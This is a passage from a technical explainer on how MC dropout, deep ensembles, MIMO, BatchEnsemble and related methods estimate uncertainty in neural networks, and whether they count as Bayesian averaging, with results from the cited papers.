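| Observations | Dropout estimate | Dropout spread | Bayesian spread |
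|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.0095 |

The two spreads are nearly equal at ten observations, but only by coincidence. To narrow the dropout spread, the engineer would have to add units or drop fewer of them.

Osband and colleagues also prove a more general result for networks of any design. Suppose you copy every training example 1,000 times. Dropout training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a penalty, and copying doesn't change the average, so the best weights and the spread stay the same. But a Bayesian who saw the same results 1,000 times would become far more certain. Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. The argument also depends on keeping the weight decay fixed, which amounts to changing the prior. Reducing the weight decay in proportion would fix the problem with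 copies, but it wouldn't fix the problem shown in the table above.

In deeper networks the spread is less rigid. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks whose activation functions level off, using dropout rates of 10% and 20%. The spread was wider at first in the 20% networks, but by the end of training the two were almost indistinguishable. In the one-layer example, the spread relative to the estimate would stay 50% wider at the higher rate, so the deeper networks' weights must have adjusted to compensate. However, the experiment used one small dataset and varied the dropout rate, not the amount of data. When Osband and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on more and more data, its dropout spread didn't converge. An ensemble trained on resampled data behaved much more reasonably.

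The difference matters when a system acts on its uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one model from its posterior at each step and takes the action that looks best under that model, so it explores less as the posterior narrows. Osband and colleagues consider a choice between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other. If the agent uses dropout masks as its draws, the chance of drawing a mask that removes every unit behind its estimate for the better machine never falls to zero. Its losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with a sounder posterior they grow only about as fast as the logarithm of that number.

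Gal and Ghahramani's own experiment with a simulated agent fits this. An agent that used dropout for Thompson sampling passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while one that explored by making random moves at a set rate took 175. After about 1,000 batches the dropout agent seemed to stop improving, which they explained by saying that it was still sampling random moves.

### Too confident between clusters of data

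Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for networks with one hidden layer, sometimes no choice of learned weights can give a sensible spread.

Suppose dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. Unit i outputs hᵢ(x) = max(0, aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ changes along a straight line as x does, and wᵢ is its weight in the last layer. The variance of the output is

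q(1 − q) Σᵢ wᵢ² hᵢ(x)²

This is the same expression as the penalty that dropout adds to the squared error in a linear model. Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so each term is convex, and so is their sum. The variance at any point on the line between two inputs is therefore never higher than the larger of the variances at those inputs.

If the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, a Bayesian would be more uncertain in the gap. Foong and colleagues confirmed this with a slow but accurate sampling method, and with exact calculations for an infinitely wide network. MC dropout was as confident in the gap as at the data. A better optimiser or a different prior can't fix this, because no member of the family can produce the extra uncertainty in the gap.

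A second hidden layer removes the limit. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers and enough units, the family can match any continuous average prediction and any continuous variance, to any accuracy and at any dropout rate. If dropout also removes inputs, this fails at every depth. But training doesn't find these solutions. In the two-cluster problem, the dropout networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap, and extra layers didn't help. When the researchers started the approximation from weights that already gave a good spread in the gap, training on the variational objective removed that spread. They conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

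They also looked at a practical use, on a dataset of 11,934 measurements from naval engines. Each model started with five labelled examples, and then fifty times in a row the researchers added the example with the largest spread. If the spread measures what the model doesn't know, this should beat adding examples at random. The figures are the typical errors on held-out data, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

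| Hidden layers | Exact Bayesian, by spread | Exact Bayesian, at random | MC dropout, by spread | MC dropout, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The exact calculation, again for an infinitely wide network, cut the error to about a third. With one hidden layer, choosing by dropout's spread was three times worse than choosing at random, and dropout's best result was a gain of about 10% with three layers. Dropout's spread did not fall in clusters that the procedure had already sampled heavily, the behaviour Osband and colleagues had warned about. The researchers picked this dataset because they had already seen such methods fail on it, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

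### Usefulness without the theory

MC dropout can still serve as an easily computed warning signal without the Bayesian justification. It adds no parameters, works on any network already trained with dropout, and can run its passes in parallel. Le Folgoc and colleagues described it in 2021 as a mainstream method in medical imaging, while arguing against it.

In an early benchmark, Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, scoring each method by the probability it gave to held-out answers. Dropout had the best average score on all ten, including the naval dataset, on which Foong and colleagues later found it very poor at choosing examples. The held-out examples were random, so they resembled the training data, and the benchmark is a weak test of the spread of dropout's predictions where data are missing.

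It isn't clear how much of the score came from the spread between subnetworks. The networks had only 50 hidden units, and the dropout rates were 5% or 0.5%. At the lower rate, about 78% of passes keep every hidden unit, so much of the stated uncertainty must have come from the constant for noise in the data, which the researchers tuned on held-out examples. On one dataset, of Boston house prices, they also tried a dropout rate of zero. Dropout improved the score modestly, from −2.59 to −2.46, and the better of the two rival methods scored −2.57. Foong and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the success of such methods comes from any resemblance to the exact Bayesian answer.

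MC dropout is also an option only for networks trained with dropout, which excludes most large language models.

### Learning the dropout rate

A natural reply to Osband is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) derives the same match between dropout and variational inference, describes the resulting uncertainty as "effectively fixed in advance" by the dropout probability, and suggests learning that probability.

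The variational objective can be used to set the dropout rate. Its penalty, KL(r(W) ‖ p(W)), gets smaller as the masks become more random. When the rate is fixed, this part of the penalty is constant and has no effect on training. When the rate can change, training balances this part against the loss summed over all the examples. Only the loss grows with the number of examples, so the best rate drops fewer units as data accumulate, and the spread can shrink. Concrete dropout (2017) sets the rates in this way. Osband and colleagues accept that it improves the approximation in the long run, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how fast this happens or how close the result is to exact inference.

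An earlier method, from *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), has a more serious problem. It starts from Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit's output by a random number close to 1 instead of by 0 or 1, and can learn a separate dropout rate for each layer or unit. To keep the penalty from shrinking the weights, it uses a prior in which the probability density of a weight w is proportional to 1/|w|. The area under this curve is infinite, both near zero and far from it. Hron and colleagues show that with common kinds of network the area under the posterior is then infinite too, so the method has no valid posterior to approximate.

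Cutting the prior off at some smallest and largest weight doesn't help. In their example with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean can go to zero, to any positive number or to infinity as the limits widen, depending on how one widens them. They suggest treating the method as ordinary training with a penalty, which may still predict well. This objection doesn't apply to Gal and Ghahramani's argument, which uses a proper bell-curve prior.

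### Where the votes come from

A subnetwork's vote is the probability of drawing its mask. If it keeps k of N units, that is

qᵏ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

If each of ten units is kept with probability q = 0.8, the full network gets 10.7% of the weight in the average and any particular subnetwork with five units gets 0.01%, regardless of how well either one fits the data.

Suppose two subnetworks keep the same number of units, and the first gives every training label a probability of 0.9 while the second gives every label 0.8. If they start with equal priors, then after 100 examples Bayes' rule favours the first by (0.9/0.8)¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000 to 1. Dropout still counts them equally in its average, however many examples there are. Training can improve a bad subnetwork through the shared weights, but it can't reduce that subnetwork's share of the average.

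Le Folgoc and colleagues treat dropout as a model in which each weight has a random on/off switch, with a prior probability q of being on. A Bayesian would update the probabilities of the switches after seeing the data. MC dropout instead finds a single best setting of the weights and draws the switches from the prior, without updating their probabilities. In practice the user often picks the q that gives the best accuracy, so the data affect how the switches are drawn, but only through that choice.

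Learning a separate dropout rate for every unit gives the data more influence, because training can reduce the weight in the average of every subnetwork that contains a harmful unit. But 1,000 units have only 1,000 rates for about 10³⁰¹ subnetworks, and each subnetwork's weight in the average is a product of one factor per unit. Suppose the network predicts well when it keeps exactly one of two units, and badly when it keeps both or neither. A Bayesian average could divide the weight evenly between the two good cases, but independent rates can't. Always keeping one unit and never the other discards one good case, and setting both rates to one half gives half of the weight to subnetworks that predict badly.

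## How do deep ensembles differ from dropout, and are they Bayesian?

Dropout's subnetworks all come from one set of trained weights. The members of a deep ensemble are clearly separate models, since they share no weights and each can do the task alone. This makes the deep ensemble a useful benchmark for dropout. If dropout's subnetworks were just as distinct, they should disagree with one another about as much as the members of a deep ensemble do.

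### How to build one

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

1. Make several copies of one network design (five by default) and give each copy its own random starting weights.
2. Train each copy on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order for each.
3. Run every trained network on the new input and take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, with equal weights.

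To predict a number, each network outputs a best guess and a variance for the noise around it. The ensemble's variance is the average of these variances plus the variance of the guesses. If two networks guess 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from their disagreement.

Deep ensembles train each network on the full training set instead of using bagging, which trains each one on a random resample. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the researchers found that training on resamples made their ensembles worse. Different starting weights and a different order of examples gave the networks enough variety. The 360 separate networks in the 2013 dropout experiment each trained on a resample, which may partly explain why they did worse than a single dropout network.

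On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%. An ensemble of five networks cut this to 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten cut it to 18.7%.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also compared five-network ensembles with published MC dropout results on ten regression datasets. The ensembles gave a higher probability to the held-out answers on eight datasets, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. Dropout's point predictions were closer to the correct answers on eight of the ten. The ensemble's networks also estimated the noise separately for each input, while the dropout networks used one constant noise level, so some of the ensemble's advantage may not come from averaging.

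Deep ensembles and MC dropout differed most clearly on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters, for which no digit label could be right. MC dropout labeled some letters as digits with high confidence. The ensemble's predictions became much less confident as the researchers added networks.

### Measuring how much the members differ

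In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether training from different starting weights produces networks that differ in their predictions. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and three network designs with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They measured the share of images that a network labeled differently from another network, then divided it by the first network's error rate.

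Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the error rate because a less accurate network disagrees more often just by making more mistakes. Suppose a reference network is right on 90% of images and another is right on 80%. They would disagree on about 11% of images if the second were a copy of the first with some predicted labels changed at random, and on about 28% if their mistakes were independent. Fort and colleagues derived formulas for both limits and found that separately trained networks fell between them, so even these networks make many of the same mistakes.

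The researchers then took one trained network and sampled other networks around it in four ways:

- They applied dropout masks with randomly chosen dropout rates.
- They moved the weights away from the solution in random directions.
- They fitted a bell curve to each weight's recent values during training and drew new weights from these curves.
- They did the same with a joint bell curve that captured the main ways in which the weights had moved together.

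At any given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed with the reference network more than any of these samples did. The gap was wider on harder datasets with more powerful networks. The samples' weights could be very different from the reference network's while their predictions were nearly the same.

They also ran the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of digits, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten categories. For each method they drew five networks and measured how far the networks' probabilities were from their average, where zero means that all five agree.

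| Where the five networks came from | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments of one training run | 0.153 |
| Joint bell curve around one solution | 0.087 |
| Separate bell curve for each weight | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues give no such number for dropout, but in their plots of predictions on CIFAR-10, the dropout samples cluster around the network they came from, well away from the networks trained from other starting weights.

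This is probably because a dropout mask only removes units. The remaining units still detect what they learned to detect in the single training run, and the connections between them stay the same. A network with different starting weights learns its own features and can end up relying on different ones. When the researchers varied the starting weights and the order of the examples separately, both made a difference, but the starting weights mattered more. Dropout training also penalises subnetworks for disagreeing, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are trained independently.

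The two smaller networks in the experiment trained with a dropout rate of only 10%, rather than the original 50%, so their subnetworks overlapped heavily from the beginning. At 50% the subnetworks would overlap less, although training would also push them harder to agree.

### Under shifted data

Differences between ensemble members should matter most on inputs unlike the training data, where a single network can be confidently wrong. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on such inputs. Their photograph tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Their ensembles had ten members, and MC dropout averaged 128 passes.

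The table gives the median over all the distorted versions. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the calibration error is the typical gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Lower is better for both.

| | One network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
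| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

Dropout improved calibration on both datasets, but its Brier score on ImageNet was worse than a single ordinary network's. The ensemble had the best Brier score on both. Ovadia and colleagues also tested text, advertising and genetic data, and ensembles usually did best. The two exceptions were MNIST digits, where another approximate Bayesian method did best under strong shifts, and the advertising data, where dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categorical entries. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five members.

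More recent comparisons find that ensembles help more with some tasks than others. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested many uncertainty methods on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive when the system could decline to answer the questions it was least sure about, but a deep ensemble was clearly better at detecting images from outside the training categories, such as close-ups of textures.

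Another way to improve an ensemble might be to make each member Bayesian, so that it also averages over weights near its own solution. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that plain ensembles, once large enough, generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian members on in-domain measures. The Bayesian members did better out-of-domain, but with worse in-domain performance.

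### Alike in-domain, different outside it

Members of an ensemble can agree closely on familiar inputs even though they have learned different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

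On new examples like those in the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 28% of examples instead of 6.9%.

The researchers then used a test set called HANS, which catches networks that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This shortcut often works in the training data, but it fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On another type of sentence it ranged from 4% to 76%. Guessing would score 50%.

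The networks' results were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Nearly all the networks failed on passive sentences, for example, where the best score was 4%. For some kinds of sentence, the training data apparently didn't determine whether a network would use the shortcut, so the outcome depended on small random differences.

Averaging doesn't fix this. If the networks are right on 19% of the swapped pairs on average, a majority vote of all 100 can be right on at most about 38%, because a correct majority needs at least half of the votes. The other networks would usually outvote the few that learned more of the grammar.

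The networks diverged even though all 100 started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the networks that relied on the shortcut and those that didn't lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, and moving directly from one basin to another means passing through settings with higher loss.

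So the same training data can fit several rules, as with the robot that might be heading for either the charger or the lift. But McCoy and colleagues compared 100 trained networks with one another, so their results don't show that any single network contained both rules and selected between them.

### More disagreement is not always better

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested, on nearly 600 ensembles, whether training the members to disagree more improves the ensemble. As with dropout's geometric mean, the ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members minus a term for their disagreement, so extra disagreement helps only if it raises the average loss by less than it raises the disagreement term.

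Encouraging members to disagree improved ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large networks worse. For large networks, discouraging disagreement often did no harm. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that most of a large network's predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose two members both give the right label a probability of 99%, so the ensemble's loss is 0.01. They can differ much only if one of them lowers its probability, and if it drops to 80%, the ensemble's loss rises to 0.11.

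Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. Mixing different designs helped slightly, but using more powerful networks helped much more, even though these networks disagreed less with each other.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) examines whether one larger network could replace the whole ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier tried doubling the number of filters, the feature detectors in an image network. At medium and strong levels of distortion, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many as a single original network, so the comparison wasn't at equal size. The extra width alone didn't reproduce the ensemble's advantage, but a much larger or better-designed single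 network still might.

### The case for calling them Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. They relied on Minka's distinction between Bayesian averaging and model combination.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, disagreed, arguing that the defining feature of a Bayesian method is that it predicts with many settings of the weights instead of relying on one. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, says that this matters more than the prior or even Bayes' rule. Ordinary training can also count as a crude Bayesian approximation. With weight decay, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, so training looks for a peak of the posterior, and that single point then stands in for the whole distribution.

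In a large network, a single setting of the weights approximates the Bayesian average poorly, because many settings fit the data well but predict differently. A deep ensemble finds several of them. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a good estimate of the Bayesian prediction doesn't require draws from the posterior. If one can train only a few networks, they should fit the data well and differ in their predictions, because a second network that predicts the same as the first doesn't change the average.

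Suppose the posterior puts 60% of its probability on a region of weights where the network assigns "cat" a probability of 90%, and 40% on a region where it assigns 20%. The exact Bayesian prediction is 62%. One trained network from the first region gives 90%, and so would averaging any number of samples close to it. An ensemble with one network from each region gives 55%, which is much closer to the exact prediction.

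### The case against

In the same example, the ensemble does worse than the single network if the posterior puts 95% on the first region and 5% on the second. The exact prediction is then 86.5%, which is much closer to the single network's 90% than to the ensemble's 55%.

Over many runs, a region of weight settings gets a share of a deep ensemble's vote equal to the proportion of random starts from which training ends there. This depends on how the engineer draws the starting weights and on the paths that training takes. The region's posterior probability depends on how well its settings fit the data, how probable they are under the prior, and how large the region is. The two could be similar, but the method neither measures the posterior probability nor adjusts the votes to match it.

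Reweighting the finished networks by their fit wouldn't help either, because nearly all the weight would go to one member, as in the coin example. With equal priors and 50,000 examples, a member whose loss is only 0.001 lower per example would get e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as much weight as another. The equal vote works because it doesn't apply Bayes' rule to the members.

In a small example in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an ensemble found several of the posterior's peaks, but the average and spread of its predictions clearly differed from the results of careful sampling of the posterior.

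### Comparison with the actual posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues approximated the posterior as closely as they could. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches exact draws from the posterior if it runs long enough. A single draw can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, so they spread the work over 512 specialised chips. They applied the method to a 20-layer image network and a smaller network that classified film reviews.

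The posterior average did better than standard training and deep ensembles on inputs like the training data. The ensembles were not designed to be Bayesian, and their predictions differed from the posterior's. But they were closer to the posterior's than the predictions of standard variational inference, a Bayesian approximation of the kind that MC dropout belongs to. Izmailov and colleagues take this as support for Wilson and Izmailov's view.

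However, they also found that networks with nearly exact posterior averaging did surprisingly badly on shifted data. Deep ensembles do well on such data, which is one of the main reasons people use them. If the posterior itself does badly there, an ensemble's resemblance to it can't explain the ensemble's success.

The researchers also concluded that the posterior has connected regions containing very different functions, so different functions need not lie in separate basins. They ran the sampler from several starts and compared the variety of predictions in a single long run with the variety across all the runs together. The single run covered nearly as much variety for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the test images and 98% on the film reviews. This is compatible with Fort and colleagues' finding that winding paths of low loss connect separately trained networks, and that the predictions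 change along these paths even though the loss hardly does. Their samples around one solution may therefore have been alike because their methods didn't travel far enough in the right directions, and a separate start may just be an easy way to reach a different function.

### Where the dispute stands

*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023) connects deep ensembles theoretically to variational inference. This connection doesn't by itself settle whether each network has the right weight in the average. Dropout also has a variational derivation, but the weight it gives each subnetwork doesn't depend on how well that subnetwork fits the data.

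Researchers still describe deep ensembles as both Bayesian and frequentist. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) presents them as a way to approximate the posterior, while *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is subtitled "A Frequentist Perspective". Part of the disagreement is over what "Bayesian" means. Deep ensembles are Bayesian if the word means averaging over several good settings of the weights, but not if it means weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability, though their predictions can be a fair approximation to that weighted average. Either way, a deep ensemble literally averages over models, because it runs complete networks and combines their answers.

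### How distinct one network's subnetworks are

Dropout's subnetworks also give complete answers, but they seem to be variations on one solution. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, dropout samples stayed close to the network they came from, while networks trained from separate starts made different mistakes. Ovadia and colleagues found that averaging dropout's passes helped less than averaging separate networks, and made the Brier score worse on ImageNet. We would expect this if the passes mostly repeat each other's errors. It could also happen because dropout removes part of the network on each pass, which can make each pass less accurate.

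A trained network contains an astronomical number of subnetworks, one for each dropout mask. That number is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. Five networks trained from different random initializations can make more varied predictions than a large sample of one network's subnetworks.

These experiments only cover random masks, which remove units without regard to what the units do. Such masks would almost never isolate a part of the network that had learned a different rule. A deliberate search might find such a part, and researchers have also designed networks to hold several predictors.

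## Can one network hold several complete predictors?

One network can hold several complete predictors if engineers train it to. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) fitted several image classifiers into one network of ordinary size. They reasoned that because one can often remove 70–80% of a network's connections without losing accuracy, a single predictor needs only about a quarter of them, and there should be room for three or four.

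### Several inputs and several outputs

They called the method MIMO, for "multi-input multi-output". With three predictors it works like this:

1. Widen the first layer so that it takes three images side by side, and give the last layer three separate sets of class scores. Leave the layers in between as they are.
2. At each training step, draw three images independently from the training set and run them through the network together.
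3. Compute the loss of each output on the label of its own image only, and add up the three losses.
4. After training, feed the network three copies of one new image and take the arithmetic mean of the three outputs' probabilities.

The independent draws in step 2 keep the predictors separate. A random photograph of a truck carries no information about whether another photograph shows a frog, so the first output learns to ignore the second image. Havasi and colleagues also tried a network whose three outputs shared a single input image. Those outputs used the same features and gave nearly identical predictions.

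The researchers checked in several ways that MIMO's predictors were separate. Two predictors chose different labels for the same test image as often as separately trained networks did. In a small network, the researchers also gradually mixed one predictor's input and output weights with another's. Accuracy dropped at the intermediate mixtures, so the predictors lay in separate loss basins.

Finally, they measured how much each unit's value changed when they held one image fixed and swapped the others for random ones. Their main test network has 8,190 such values, and almost all of them responded to one image and hardly at all to the others. Listing the units that respond to each image would therefore give a mask for that image's predictor.

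MIMO meets all three conditions for averaging over sub-models. Each output is a complete answer that can be scored separately, each has a fixed and equal weight, and the final prediction is their arithmetic mean. MIMO is therefore a literal ensemble inside one network, though not a Bayesian one.

The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories:

| | Accuracy | Loss | Accuracy on distorted images | Time per image |
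|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 51.4% | 0.63 ms |
| Three outputs, one shared image | 79.5% | 0.834 | 52.1% | 0.64 ms |
| MIMO with three predictors | 82.0% | 0.690 | 53.7% | 0.64 ms |
| Four separate networks | 82.7% | 0.666 | 54.1% | 2.54 ms |

MIMO gets most of the benefit of four networks in the time it takes to run one, but training it takes about as much compute as training an ensemble.

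### When the network is too small

Each predictor becomes less accurate as more of them share the network, and the ensemble did best with two to four. On ImageNet, a standard 50-layer network didn't have enough capacity for even two independent predictors.

Havasi and colleagues addressed this by making the predictors less independent. During training, they showed both predictors the same image with probability 0.6, which let them share features. Accuracy rose to 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for one ordinary network. As the probability of showing the same image approaches 1, the two predictors become highly correlated and averaging them no longer helps. A network with twice as many filters needed less sharing.

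So separate predictors use up capacity, and they appear when training penalises any mixing between them. Ordinary training has no such penalty.

### One weight matrix, several members

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, took a cheaper route, in which the members share nearly all of their weights. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member i has two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. Its weight for the connection from unit a to unit b is

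W(a, b) × rᵢ(a) × sᵢ(b)

Each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs in its own way. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 shared weights, and each member adds 1,000 numbers. Four members need 254,000 numbers, while four separate layers would need a million.

These small adjustments can help one network handle many tasks. Wen and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks with different categories, trained the shared weights on the first task, and then trained only the adjustments and a new last layer for each later task. The final network had about 30 million weights, compared with 25 million for an ordinary one. It did consistently better than a baseline of the same size that retuned only the network's normalisation settings for each task.

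But the members may differ very little when they all learn the same task. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ensembles of four on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the members' probabilities were from their average, as Fort and colleagues had done:

| Test images | Separate networks | MC dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
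| Strongly distorted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Photographs of digits | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.8%, slightly below the 94.1% of a single network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the members' weights were almost the same too. (The dropout figures come from a network that was an ordinary one during training, with dropout switched on only afterwards.)

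This conflicts with earlier results. Havasi and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members were correlated but clearly more varied than outputs sharing one image. Four members together reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wen and colleagues reported that the members differ about as much as separate networks when training data are scarce, because the weights then stay closer to their random starting values. Zamyatin and colleagues attributed the discrepancy largely to scale, since the original experiments used wider and deeper networks and trained them for much longer.

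They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings available to separate networks. This is a weak explanation for the members' similarity, which more likely arose because nothing in training pushed them apart. Two points on a flat sheet can be far apart even though the sheet fills almost none of the room, and the 100 ImageNet tasks show that the same kind of adjustment can produce very different predictors.

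### Weak members, strong average

BatchEnsemble has done well on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as customer records. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) tested a version with 32 members on 46 datasets, and it was the best neural network overall.

Each member of the ensemble is a complete but poor predictor that overfits, and even the best of the 32 is no better than a plain network trained alone. Their average generalises much better, which is only possible if they make different mistakes. After training, the researchers could cut the ensemble to about nine members on average with little loss.

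The network with shared weights did better than a version with 32 fully separate networks trained side by side, much as one dropout network did better than the 360 separate networks in the dropout experiment. Too many members hurt performance, but larger networks could hold more. The members also used capacity that a plain network wastes, as the share of units that never became active fell from 29% to 14%.

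Most of the adjustments were unnecessary. When Gorishniy and colleagues kept only the first one, which rescales the input columns differently for each member, the network did slightly better than with the full set in its original form. This version is one network that processes 32 rescaled copies of the same data. *TabLoRA* (2026), a later design, also made large gains on several datasets by giving each member its own version of the input.

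*LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) made the amount of disagreement adjustable by giving each member a richer adjustment to the shared weights and varying how large the adjustments were at the start of training. On one dataset, the share of test cases on which two members chose different labels rose from about 1% or less to 14–17%. The ensembles were right about 73% of the time on that dataset. Two predictors with that accuracy and independent mistakes would disagree on about 39% of cases, so even the most varied members shared many of their errors. Accuracy generally improved as disagreement rose from the lowest settings, but the best setting depended on the dataset.

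### Members assembled from shared blocks

In *Virtual neural networks*, Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026) build networks that share whole blocks of layers. They cut two networks of the same design into 11 blocks each, then build each "virtual" network by randomly choosing a block from one of the two at each position. This allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. They train 10 or 20 of these together and average their predictions.

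On CIFAR-10, 20 virtual networks built from two small networks together reached 93.4% accuracy, the same as an ordinary ensemble of four and better than an ensemble of two (92.8%). The virtual networks disagreed on 8% of images, compared with 9% for separate networks. A single virtual network run alone reached 92.1%, slightly above the 91.7% of a network trained alone. These accuracies are the best of ten runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

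The virtual networks were less varied on a harder dataset with 100 categories, some of which had only a few training images. They disagreed on 29% of images, compared with 52% for separate networks, and the ordinary ensemble of four was more accurate (41.3% against 40.7%).

Any two virtual networks share about half of their blocks, so the complete predictors are not separate from one another. Hurtik and colleagues suggest that sharing improves the blocks because each must work with several different blocks before it. This resembles the argument that dropout forces units to work in many contexts. When the researchers trained only on the loss of the averaged prediction, the networks learned slowly and did badly, so they had to add each member's own loss.

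### Ensembles of pruned subnetworks

An ensemble can also consist of subnetworks within a single model. Masksembles fixes a few partly overlapping masks before training and trains only the subnetworks they define. When Hurtik and colleagues ran it with five masks on the same small network, the members disagreed on 13% of CIFAR-10 images, more than separate networks did. But the ensemble's accuracy was only 83.2%, and the ratio of disagreement to error rate, which Fort and colleagues also used, was about 0.8 for Masksembles and 1.1 for the separate networks. So the masked subnetworks shared more of their errors, although this result comes from a rival team's run of the method.

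Hurtik and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much the masks remove. If the masks remove little, the subnetworks are too similar for averaging to help much, and if they remove a lot, each subnetwork is weak.

Kobayashi and colleagues pruned one pretrained language model in several different ways and combined the resulting "tickets" into an ensemble with varied predictions. They fine-tuned each ticket separately, so the original model held starting points for several predictors rather than the finished predictors.

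### Residual networks as collections of paths

In MIMO, TabM and the virtual networks, each member has its own training loss, whereas an ordinary network has a single loss on its final output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) that residual networks, a common design, behave like ensembles even without separate losses.

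A residual network adds each block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, an input x becomes

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

A signal can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and a network with 54 blocks has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

The researchers tested this idea by deleting layers from trained networks. Deleting one layer from an older design without skip connections reduced its accuracy to roughly that of guessing. Deleting one block from a 110-layer residual network usually made little difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. The error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks. They interpreted this as ensemble-like behaviour, because half of the paths through the network still work after one block is deleted.

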